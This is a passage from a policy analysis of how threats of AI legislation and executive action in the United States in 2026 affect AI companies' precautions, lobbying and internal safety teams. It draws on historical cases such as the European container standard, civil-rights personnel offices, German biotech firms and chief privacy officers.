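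The bipartisan draft under negotiation was a more plausible threat. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But Stan reported that the draft would also override state AI laws, which many companies might welcome. Some technology executives were calling for regulation, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). If a bill would burden a company only a little, or even help it, the company has no reason to restrain itself to prevent the bill from passing, and more reason to influence the wording.

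Most of the remaining pressure for a law before the election disappeared on 29 September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, told Everett and Gold that their committee would not act before then. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory safety-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, appeared at the White House with AI executives that day and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

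Cruz's objection shows that companies needed only one friendly senator to stop the bill by that route, so they had no need to offer safety measures in exchange. It shows little about how the bill would have fared in an ordinary vote. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Days later, however, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for Democrats to win control of Congress in the November elections. Companies may have been responding more to laws they expected from the next Congress than to bills in this one. A defeated bill can also influence companies later. Álvarez Ugarte gives the example of major internet companies voluntarily adopting some provisions of SOPA and PIPA, two American copyright bills, after Congress abandoned them.

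### Executive action without a new law

In June 2026, the executive branch acted on AI companies without waiting for Congress when President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to frontier models before wider release. The order was weak on paper. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, notes that it stopped well short of a mandate and that an earlier draft had a much longer review window.

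The administration had also imposed export controls on Anthropic in a case involving its Fable model. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* traces the controls to a warning from Amazon about jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into bypassing its safety guardrails. The case showed every other developer that the administration was willing to impose binding restrictions. By July, both Anthropic and OpenAI had received the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their newest models, which Axios thought would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

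This threat was stronger than the bills. It rested on existing powers, so no senator could block it, and the administration had already shown it was willing to use them. Export controls can also cut a company off from foreign customers. The company's launch date served as a deadline, since every week of negotiation delayed its revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew the lesson that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims".

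The government's weak point was technical competence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needed $84 million a year to do what Trump's AI Action Plan required of it. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts.

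Government and industry had also not agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify intervention. One person familiar with the dispute thought that a standard for judging severity might have made the export controls unnecessary. Without such a standard, a company has a reason to do something about jailbreaks but can't know in advance how much will satisfy officials, and it may gain more from good relations with them than from a better safeguard.

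The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. This strengthens the objection about judicial review, because a competitor or member of the public who thought the government's review too lax or too strict would struggle to identify a decision to challenge. The arrangement could also end quickly. Trump had already scrapped the reporting requirements in Biden's order, and a president can withdraw a voluntary scheme even more easily.

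Since July the administration has moved further towards voluntary arrangements. In July it and the companies were discussing standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and determine who could use new models at home and abroad. The June order called for a voluntary framework by 1 August, and the White House accord followed in September. The testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In early November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

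Those concerns affect how credible the threat is. Companies have a reason to spend money on safeguards and the staff who build them if they believe that test results decide whether the government will object to a model, but they have more reason to spend it on lobbyists if they believe that the White House decides on political grounds.

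## When a threat produces political resistance instead

A firm that faces a possible law can also resist it politically, which means spending money to defeat, weaken or override the rule instead of meeting its aim. For example, a company resists a testing requirement if it pays lobbyists to get it deleted or funds the election opponents of the legislator who wrote it.

### Complying early, lobbying or doing nothing

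Suppose a law would cost a firm $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing, so that doing nothing has an expected cost of $50 million. Complying early costs $15 million and cuts the chance to 30%, for a total of $45 million. Lobbying costs $5 million and also cuts the chance to 30%, for a total of $35 million, so the firm lobbies. If lobbying costs m and leaves the law with probability p2, the firm prefers it to early compliance when:

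m + p2 × L < c + p1 × L

As before, L is the cost of the law, c the cost of complying early and p1 the law's probability after early compliance.

A costlier rule makes lobbying more attractive, because the early compliance needed to head off a rule tends to grow with the rule's demands, while a lobbyist's fee may not. If the law would cost $200 million and early compliance $30 million, and the probabilities stay the same, the expected total cost is $90 million with early compliance and $65 million with lobbying. Lobbying's advantage therefore grows from $10 million to $25 million.

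Lobbying is also worthwhile when a small sum can have a large effect. In a closely divided legislature, one changed vote can decide a bill, and the same $5 million might cut the bill's chance of passing to 10%. Sympathetic officials make lobbying cheaper still. If voluntary measures cannot avert the rule, as ByteDance found when it moved its American data, early compliance serves no political purpose and only lobbying can change the odds.

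This comparison leaves out that if the law passes anyway, a firm that complied early has already done some of the required work, whereas money spent on lobbying is gone. Suppose the $15 million programme would cut the later cost of the law from $100 million to $60 million. Early compliance would then cost $33 million in total, slightly less than lobbying.

### The European container standard

In the early 1990s, European freight travelled in many incompatible containers. The standard international container wastes space when loaded with the pallets that European warehouses use, so road, rail and water transport operators had developed their own containers. According to Meyer, who drew on 18 interviews, companies that combined road and rail transport began working on a common standard in the mid-1990s, in a technical committee of the European Committee for Standardization. By May 1997 they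 had a preliminary agreement on a long and a short container. The design held up to 33 pallets, while a comparable international container held 25, and operators could stack it and lift it from above, as ships and barges require.

In April 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Companies would still have been free to ignore it, but the Commission hinted that if they did, it would later require or subsidise compliance, and refused to explain how. Rumours spread about tax incentives, conditions on EU funding and a deadline for withdrawing other containers. The Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing legislation, so companies took the threat seriously.

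Road hauliers, barge operators and short-sea shipping lines had stayed out of the committee because taking part was expensive. Now that the standard might become compulsory, they joined to change or stop it. The committee's consensus broke down, and the standards body never called a vote.

Opponents also appealed to politicians. Barge operators argued that many barges could carry only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, losing a quarter of their capacity. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. The European Parliament backed it, but with a narrower container that could no longer carry the pallets. The Commission restored the width. After a new Commission took office, however, officials who preferred to leave the choice of transport to the market prevailed, and the Commission withdrew the proposal on 25 March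 2008. It also loosened the rules it had set out to tighten, reinterpreting its limits on vehicle size to allow 45-foot containers, which the shipping industry had long wanted.

Meyer's explanation is that companies in one industry want different rules. A small group with similar interests can agree on a standard as long as everyone else is free to ignore it. A threat to make the standard compulsory gives everyone else a reason to get involved. It also moves the decision to public bodies, where objecting takes little effort and any one body can block it. The barge operators lacked the time and expertise for the technical committee, but their trade association could make their case in Brussels.

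Meyer (2013) concludes in the journal version that the threat led directly to the failure. That conclusion may be too strong to draw from a single case. Six years passed between the preliminary agreement and the Commission's proposal, and operators who disliked the standard might never have adopted it anyway. A container standard also requires a whole industry to use one design, so some companies have to adapt their equipment to suit others. AI companies can each test their models in their own way, and a political fight over legislation need not destroy the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Threats of legislation did produce agreements in the European paper and plastics industries.

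According to Meyer, a threat brings in new opponents and gives them more places to block a rule. This part of Meyer's explanation is the most likely to apply elsewhere, and it should matter most where a rule would cost some companies much more than others, as in American AI policy.

### California's S.B. 1047

S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, meet safety requirements before training, undergo annual outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the newsletter essay *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. The legislature passed it in 2024 despite what CSIS calls significant industry pushback, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

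The fate of particular provisions is better evidence of whether the industry's campaign worked than the veto, since a governor can have doubts about a bill without being lobbied. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, one of its most controversial provisions. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations, but the requirement met fierce opposition and the signed text omits it. Illinois kept such a requirement. Resistance seems to have weakened the later laws without preventing them. California enacted S.B. 53, a lighter bill, a year after the veto.

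### The drive to override state laws

Each new state law gives companies another reason to seek federal preemption. If 20 states each have a 25% chance of passing a law that would cost a company $10 million, the company's expected cost is $50 million. To reduce that cost through voluntary effort, the company would have to satisfy 20 legislatures, but a single act of Congress could eliminate it. Even a 30% chance of such an act would be worth $15 million.

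In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, then dropped it. By November Republican lawmakers were trying again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page National Policy Framework with 27 recommendations, prepared by Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks (DHInsights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026). The administration asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set one light national standard, "not fifty discordant ones" (quoted in eWeek, *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The framework is not binding, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

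On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The bill would therefore have met part of the state laws' aim while suspending them. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

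These failures suggest that overriding a rule is much harder than blocking one. An industry can stop a bill with the help of one friendly committee chair, governor or president. To override existing state laws, it needs both chambers of Congress and the president, and its opponents can block its bill in the same way.

### The order that Trump postponed in May 2026

In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, the White House prepared an order on testing advanced models before release. An early version was compulsory, but officials later made participation voluntary, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*. Companies could give security agencies access to a model up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the leaked draft expressly ruled out being read as a compulsory licensing scheme.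 The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way.

Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump spoke to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, between the previous night and that morning. Musk and Meta dispute this, each saying that the conversation came after Trump's decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026). The evidence about Sacks is stronger, since an official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Sacks's call that morning had "derailed" the order. Semafor reported that the industry's push succeeded because it reached sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Trump said that he did not want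 to endanger America's lead over China. One of Axios's sources thought he simply hated regulation, in which case he may not have needed much persuading.

People may oppose even a voluntary scheme because of what it could become. Sacks reportedly feared that the scheme would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory (Kahn, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, 2026). A firm that shares this fear will judge a mild rule partly by the stricter rules it makes more likely.

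The victory was partial, since the order Trump signed on 2 June included a review period of up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The voluntary accord he announced in September was much closer to what the companies might have written themselves, and Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The 308-word accord provides for safety protocols and internal monitoring teams (ABC News, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*). A company can therefore lobby and regulate itself at the same time, by offering officials an undemanding pledge instead of a rule.

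### Election spending in 2026

The AI industry also spent money to influence which legislators were elected, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Their firm invests in AI companies but does not build frontier models itself, so its entry into politics is a little like that of the barge operators in Meyer's study.

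The committee copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund and using it to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward those who don't. If it works, legislators become afraid to propose rules, and the industry has to spend much less on defeating them.

The largest test was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and Leading the Future's spending may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

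AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either side in close races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), so many of these candidates might have lost whatever the super PACs did.

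The main crypto committee reported winning about 92% of its races, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Deterrence is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to write. Still, a committee that loses its biggest contests probably deters fewer legislators. Official sympathy can also fade. Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that by 6 November the White House had called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

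### The industry's reasons

Companies and investors have serious arguments against these rules. One is that a company offers the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. State rules also differ. Illinois, for example, requires outside audits, which are optional in California. Small developers can least afford the lawyers to track such differences. This is a good argument for a single national standard, though not for a weak one. But CSIS found that the state bills agree on most of their main requirements, so the current burden is probably smaller than the phrase "fifty discordant ones" implies.

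Another argument is that if American developers wait 90 days before each release and Chinese developers do not, the American lead shrinks. People who think the leading country will gain a lasting military and economic advantage can reasonably consider even a small risk of losing the lead worse than the harm testing would prevent. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May order but accept that the wait is a real drawback, and that someone could sincerely think it outweighs the security gain. The argument is strongest against long compulsory reviews and has little force against a law that only requires companies to publish their safety policies.

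Rules may also come too early, as Anthropic argued in its letter on S.B. 1047 and Wu argued about new technologies in general. Government reviewers may struggle to keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, all of which might have needed review. Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that if the government has no orderly process when a serious AI-based cyberattack comes, it will write a worse rule in a panic. Both concerns seem right, and they favour early rules that are easy to revise.

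### Why companies took different sides

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order that Trump postponed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to Sledge.

This may be partly because the same law costs companies different amounts. If a law required a testing programme that costs $15 million a year, a company that already ran one would lose nothing, while its rivals' costs would rise. It might even spend money to get the law passed. Meyer makes a similar point about the container industry, where the companies behind the proposed standard may have welcomed legislation. Anthropic's donations fit this explanation, but fit equally well with a sincere belief that the risks are serious.

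Differences between companies are a problem for the idea that regulatory threats make firms more careful. A threat adds the least motive for companies that already take precautions. It puts the most pressure on companies with few safeguards, but these also have the most to gain from defeating the rule. However, a careful company that campaigns for a law makes the threat to its rivals more credible.

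OpenAI is harder to place in the three-option choice, which treats a company as a single decision-maker. The company supported the May order and its federal testing scheme, while its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the largest donors to Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation.

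## How outside threats change influence inside a firm

OpenAI's position is less puzzling if we think of a company as a group of people who want different things. A chief executive may want to release a model this month, a safety researcher may want another round of tests, and a lawyer may not want anyone to write down what the tests found. An outside threat can change who gets their way, even if no one changes their mind.

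*From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) describes firms as coalitions of senior groups whose interests only partly align. A contested project needs someone to champion it, win allies and justify it under the company's usual spending rules. Precautions probably need such a champion too, since they tend to cost money and delay products.

### Four channels

A regulatory threat can raise an internal advocate's standing when executives rely on the advocate to explain it. Executives rarely have time to work out whether a bill would cover their product, so they ask someone. That person influences how serious they think the threat is and which responses they consider sensible. For example, a safety researcher who explains to the board that a bill would require hacking tests can also recommend which tests to run.

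The threat of regulation may also increase the safety team's budget. A testing programme that makes a costly law less likely can pay for itself even if it brings in no revenue. Without the threat, the team would have to justify the same spending against products that make money.

Safety staff can also gain a sign-off role. A company that promises officials it will test every model before release needs someone to confirm that it has done so. If that person can withhold approval, product managers have to satisfy them. This is probably the most valuable of the four gains, because it applies to every release, including those executives pay little attention to.

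Finally, an advocate whom executives are about to overrule can point to consequences outside the firm. Suppose a delay would cost $8 million, and the advocate thinks launching now carries a 5% risk of a serious accident. If an accident would cost the company $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the expected loss is $5 million, so the executives launch. If it would also lead to a law that costs the company another $200 million, the expected loss rises to $15 million, so they wait.

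The gains safety staff make from a regulatory threat probably fade at different speeds. Once a bill fails, executives stop asking about it, and warnings about it no longer persuade them. A larger budget may last until the next planning round, and a rule requiring safety staff to sign off lasts until someone changes it.

### Personnel departments after American civil rights law

Some of the best evidence comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers without defining it. In 1972 Congress allowed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to sue employers itself, and by the end of the decade discrimination suits had risen from several hundred a year to more than 5,000. Courts kept changing their position on hiring quotas and job tests. Congress also passed a workplace safety law in 1970 and a pensions law in 1974, both hard to interpret.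 None of these laws required employers to create a new department.

Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, studied which employers created personnel, health and safety, and equal-opportunity offices. Their sample covered 279 companies, public agencies and nonprofits in California, New Jersey and Virginia from 1955 to 1985. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share with a personnel office doubled to 70%, and the share with a health and safety office doubled to more than 30%. The first equal-opportunity offices or officers appeared in 1968, and 40% of the employers had one by 1985.

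Dobbin and Sutton then estimated how the yearly rate of creating each kind of office changed after the relevant law, allowing for size, unionisation and other differences. Personnel, benefits and equal-opportunity offices all spread faster. For an employer that was in one of the baseline industries and had no legal department or employment lawyer, the estimates imply that the rate of creating an equal-opportunity post was nearly seven times higher in 1972–80 than in 1961–71. Dobbin and Sutton also looked at labour relations offices, which deal with unions and were not affected by any major new law. These showed no general rise, so employers were probably not just adding departments of every kind.

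They attribute the growth largely to the vagueness of the laws. French employers had to set aside 3% of jobs for disabled people, so they could check their compliance by counting. American employers were forbidden to discriminate and needed staff to work out what that meant. If the courts kept changing their interpretation, employers needed those staff permanently.

This history shows signs of several of the channels. Management journals told executives that they needed experts to interpret the law. Barbara Boyle, writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1973, recommended placing the antidiscrimination office as high in the organisation as practical. A 1978 study that Dobbin and Sutton quote found that safety staff had gained status as "necessary defenders against costly and embarrassing mistakes". There is less evidence that specialists gained the power to block decisions.

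The safety offices, which most resemble AI safety teams, fit the theory least well. Their adoption rose clearly only after 1980, a decade after the safety law and just as the government was cutting inspections. Some employers may have enlarged existing safety departments in the 1970s, which a count of new offices would miss. The count also doesn't measure how much influence the specialists had once they were hired. These laws were already in force, so employers were unsure what the laws required and how strictly officials would enforce them, rather than whether Congress would pass them.

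### How the specialists outlasted enforcement

After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his administration halved the staff of the agency that oversaw affirmative action by federal contractors and told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to bring fewer cases. If employers had wanted specialists only as protection against the government, they should then have created fewer new posts. Dobbin and Sutton found no such slowdown. The estimated rate for equal-opportunity posts was lower than in the 1970s, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and the rate was still about four and a half times its 1961–71 level.

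*How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) traces the history of affirmative action specialists between 1961 and 1996. Employers hired them in the 1970s because enforcement was active and the law was unclear. By the time enforcement weakened, the specialists were established inside firms and had a reason to defend their programmes. They began to describe their work as diversity management and to justify it as good for business. Safety staff made similar arguments, according to Dobbin and Sutton. At one textile company, managers automated production to reduce workers' exposure to cotton dust and won over executives by documenting the gains in productivity.

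This gives some hope that a threat can have lasting effects, but a government that stops enforcing a law is a milder test than one that actively opposes the work. Appealing to profit also protects only profitable work. An AI safety team could argue that testing makes a model more reliable and so easier to sell, but few customers will pay more for a model because its developer checked whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

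### Exaggerating the danger

People who interpret a threat for executives gain more when the threat looks large. In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) argue that personnel managers and lawyers, who shaped employers' understanding of wrongful dismissal law, inflated the threat it posed. American courts had begun to let employees sue, in limited circumstances, on the grounds that the employer had broken an implied contract by firing them without good cause. Dobbin and Sutton likewise describe specialists who exaggerated the risk of lawsuits to win resources.

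Autor, Donohue and Schwab found in *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws* that the doctrine reduced employment by 0.8% to 1.7% in states whose courts adopted it, and that women and less-educated workers were hurt most at first. Employers may have been responding to real costs that their advisers had described fairly. Or their advisers may have frightened them into hiring fewer people by exaggerating the costs, in which case the exaggeration harmed jobseekers. The employment figures don't show which explanation is right.

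An advocate who exaggerates also risks losing credibility. A safety team that told its executives in early September 2026 that the Senate was about to pass an AI bill would have looked foolish by the end of the month, and the executives might have taken its next warning less seriously.

### The department that receives the pressure

In *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, Delmas and Toffel (2008) studied whether a firm's response to outside pressure depends on which of its departments have influence. In late 2003 they surveyed environmental managers at American industrial sites in eight heavily polluting industries, including chemicals, paper and electric power. Of the 3,160 sites they contacted, 493 gave answers complete enough to use. The managers rated how strongly the company's legal and marketing departments, and various outside groups, had pushed their site to improve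 its environmental performance.

Managers who rated the legal department one point more influential on a five-point scale also reported being about 23% more receptive to pressure from regulators, campaigners, local communities and the media. Those who rated marketing one point more influential reported being 34% more receptive to pressure from customers, suppliers and competitors.

The sites that paid more attention to customers and competitors were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental work. Those that paid more attention to regulators and campaigners were more likely to join voluntary government programmes. They also seemed less likely to adopt ISO 14001, although the evidence for that is weak. Delmas and Toffel suggest that lawyers distrusted the standard because it requires audits, which might uncover violations. Similarly, a lawyer at an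 AI company could object to a test for dangerous capabilities because the results would show what the company knew.

One of Delmas and Toffel's results counts against the idea that threats strengthen internal advocates. They measured political pressure in each site's state using its environmental policies, the voting records of its members of Congress and, like Maxwell and colleagues, membership of conservation groups. The estimated effect of this pressure on the legal department's influence was almost exactly zero. Customer pressure, by contrast, was associated with a slightly more influential marketing department.

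However, this is a poor test of the four channels. Delmas and Toffel measured pressure in the state where the site was, but the legal department might have been at a headquarters across the country. Some of the state ratings were more than a decade old. A legal department also may not advocate cleaner production. The result is still a reason for caution, because few studies have tested the link between outside pressure and internal influence so directly.

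### German drug firms and the anti-biotechnology movement

Weber and colleagues studied the decisions six German drug companies made between 1980 and 1990, using company documents, press coverage and 18 interviews with executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. In the early 1980s Germany was ahead of the United States in biotechnology patents per head. Environmental, church and women's groups then began campaigning against genetic engineering, which they compared to nuclear power and Nazi eugenics. The Green Party entered the federal parliament in 1983. Two years later it joined the state government of Hesse, where its environment minister revoked and blocked permits for the drug company Hoechst. Parliament did not pass a national law until 1990, so for most of the decade companies had to guess what the rules would be.

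The movement against biotechnology affected what the companies did by weakening the people who championed the technology inside them. No group of employees took up the activists' cause, and public relations departments led the companies' counter-attack. But executives who promoted biotechnology risked looking distracted from the rest of the business. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise them. Chemists whose skills the new methods threatened, and heads of other divisions who wanted the money spent on biotechnology, could cite the public's objections in arguments they were already having.

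Uncertainty about permits did further damage. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30%. Boehringer Mannheim, in conservative Bavaria, could get a facility approved in a few months, but Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt. Hoechst's board could conclude that other projects were better investments even if it disagreed with the protesters. In 1988 it decided to make future biotechnology investments outside Germany.

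The same movement affected companies differently. Bayer, BASF and Hoechst also made chemicals, so they had other uses for their money and few drug specialists on their boards. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim concentrated on drugs, kept investing in Germany and had more success bringing biotechnology products to market. They also faced less local protest, which makes it hard to tell how much their internal politics mattered. Schering is some evidence that internal politics did matter. It was based in Berlin, a centre of the movement, and largely held back from biotechnology while it was diversified. After a change of management in 1989, it began to focus on drugs, and the following year it bought two American biotechnology companies.

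Outside pressure lowered the standing of people in these companies who wanted to go ahead, an effect that none of the four channels covers. An executive at an AI company who champions a risky product could lose standing in a similar way. But the German companies mostly delayed the work, moved it or spent their money elsewhere, and Weber and colleagues did not measure whether any of the work became safer.

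### The same threat at two firms

Suppose two AI companies face a bill that would require "reasonable" precautions against people using their models for cyberattacks. One company asks its lawyers to prepare a response, and the other asks its safety engineers.

If lawyers lead a company's response, they are likely to start with its liability. They might reword its public promises, limit who can write about test results and lobby for a narrow definition of "reasonable". If engineers lead the response at another company, they are more likely to start with how someone could misuse the model. They build a test, find a weakness and ask for three weeks to fix it. Both companies then publish a safety framework, and outsiders may struggle to tell the two documents apart.

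If the bill fails, the company that relied on its lawyers has a document and perhaps some useful contacts in Congress. The company that relied on its engineers has a working test, people who know how to run it and possibly a rule requiring them to run it before each release. Because this work costs more than the lawyers' did, the company would also save more by cutting it.

However, the engineers may not stay in charge of the response for long. If legislators cannot tell whether the company has built a working filter or only written a cheaper, reassuring report, the finance director may ask the lawyers for the report instead, and executives who care only about the law will choose it. Putting engineers in charge therefore helps most when executives also care about the harm, or when officials can tell the difference.

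Companies also do not assign this work at random. A company that already respects its engineers is more likely to assign it to them, and would probably have taken more precautions anyway. To isolate the effect of who gets the work, a researcher would need cases where the assignment changed for an unrelated reason, such as the chief lawyer retiring.

Lawyers can also make safety staff more powerful. Executives might overrule an engineer who says a model is dangerous, but will find that harder if a lawyer adds that the warning would badly hurt the company in court.

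### Symbolic compliance

The main objection to the idea that threats strengthen internal advocates is that threats strengthen whoever executives accept as the person to interpret them, and that person may have no interest in caution. In September 2026 an AI company's most urgent question about the Senate bills was whether any of them would pass, and a lobbyist could answer that better than a safety researcher. Departments also compete for new work. Dobbin and Sutton found that employers with a personnel office were less likely to create a separate benefits office, perhaps because personnel managers wanted to keep the work.

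Even when the right people get the job, the result may be symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts offices, policies or reports that look like compliance but change little of what it does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman linked this to vague laws in a separate 1992 article. If nobody knows exactly what a law requires, an employer can point to a special office as evidence of good faith, and management writers of the time advised employers to do so. Vague laws therefore created jobs for specialists but also allowed employers to do little beyond hiring them. Edelman found that the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees, compared with more than seven in public agencies.

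A firm can also keep an office after abandoning the office's purpose. Dobbin and Sutton note that the new offices kept spreading in the 1980s even as some employers responded to weaker enforcement by raiding pension funds and cutting affirmative action programmes. Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* describes the apparent failure of workplace diversity measures as a central finding in this field.

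The record is mixed. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared several approaches to diversity and found that programmes worked better when the employer had made someone responsible for them. A specialist hired for appearances may also become a real advocate, since even a powerless office employs someone who knows the law and has a professional reason to press the firm to do more. The specialists Kelly and Dobbin describe became a constituency in roughly this way.

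How often a safety team has delayed or changed a product is a useful but imperfect way for an outsider to judge whether the team is influential or symbolic. A team that has never blocked a launch may be powerless, or it may have so much influence that product managers fix problems before asking for its approval.

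## Chief privacy officers and vague law

Chief privacy officers are probably the closest precedent for AI safety staff, because they too argue for caution inside technology companies.

In the early 1990s, American companies paid little attention to privacy. The management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven of them for a book published in 1994. Some had no policy on important privacy questions, and others ignored the policies they had. Executives left decisions to middle managers, one of whom told Smith that "we don't usually know the right answer, we just try something". Smith blamed the vagueness of American privacy law and recommended clearer principles similar to Europe's, with a government board to handle complaints and advise companies.

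Congress never passed a general privacy law, only laws covering particular kinds of data, such as credit reports, medical records and video rentals. Companies nevertheless began to appoint senior privacy officers. Government Technology's *Rise of the Chief Privacy Officer* traces the title to AllAdvantage, an internet advertising firm that gave it to a privacy lawyer in 1999. IBM followed in November 2000. By 2013 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had more than 12,000 members. In *Privacy in Europe* (2013) and related work, the Berkeley scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan tried to find out why companies had built strong privacy offices under such patchy law.

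### The interviews

Bamberger and Mulligan first asked academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name leading privacy officers. They then interviewed those officers, usually for about two hours, and read documents such as organisation charts and training materials. They also spoke to regulators and outside lawyers. Their 2013 article drew on more than 60 interviews, and their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, drew on more than 100 in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. However, the American findings rest on only nine leading privacy professionals, by the legal scholar Ari Waldman's count in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

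Bamberger and Mulligan say they did not intend their results to apply to companies in general. How they chose the officers may also have shaped what they found. Officers whom regulators and journalists admire are likely to spend a lot of time with them, and one of the main American findings was that leading officers spend about half their time on people outside the company. The officers were also describing their own importance.

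Surveys give a less impressive picture of ordinary companies. IAPP-EY (2015), a survey by the association and the accounting firm EY, had nearly 800 respondents and described privacy governance as "still nascent". Just under a quarter had created their organisation's privacy programme themselves, which suggests many programmes were new. A year earlier, IAPP's *Benchmarking Privacy Management and Investments of the Fortune 1000* (2014) estimated that 1,000 of the largest American companies spent about $2.4 billion on privacy, an average of $2.4 million each. But only 23% of the roughly 275 privacy heads it approached replied. Companies with large programmes were probably more likely to answer, so the true figure may be lower.

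### Why uncertainty gave officers influence

The main American privacy regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress did not specify which uses of personal data count as unfair. The FTC began working on online privacy in the mid-1990s and gradually defined "unfair or deceptive" through enforcement cases, workshops, reports and checks of company websites. It sometimes acted against practices that a company had partly disclosed to its customers, and it took up complaints from campaign groups. A company could therefore obey every privacy statute and still face FTC action.

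Laws in forty-five states required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their data, which made failures harder to hide. Press coverage followed, and boards began to pay attention. According to *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), some chief privacy officers had their jobs because of FTC cases against their employers.

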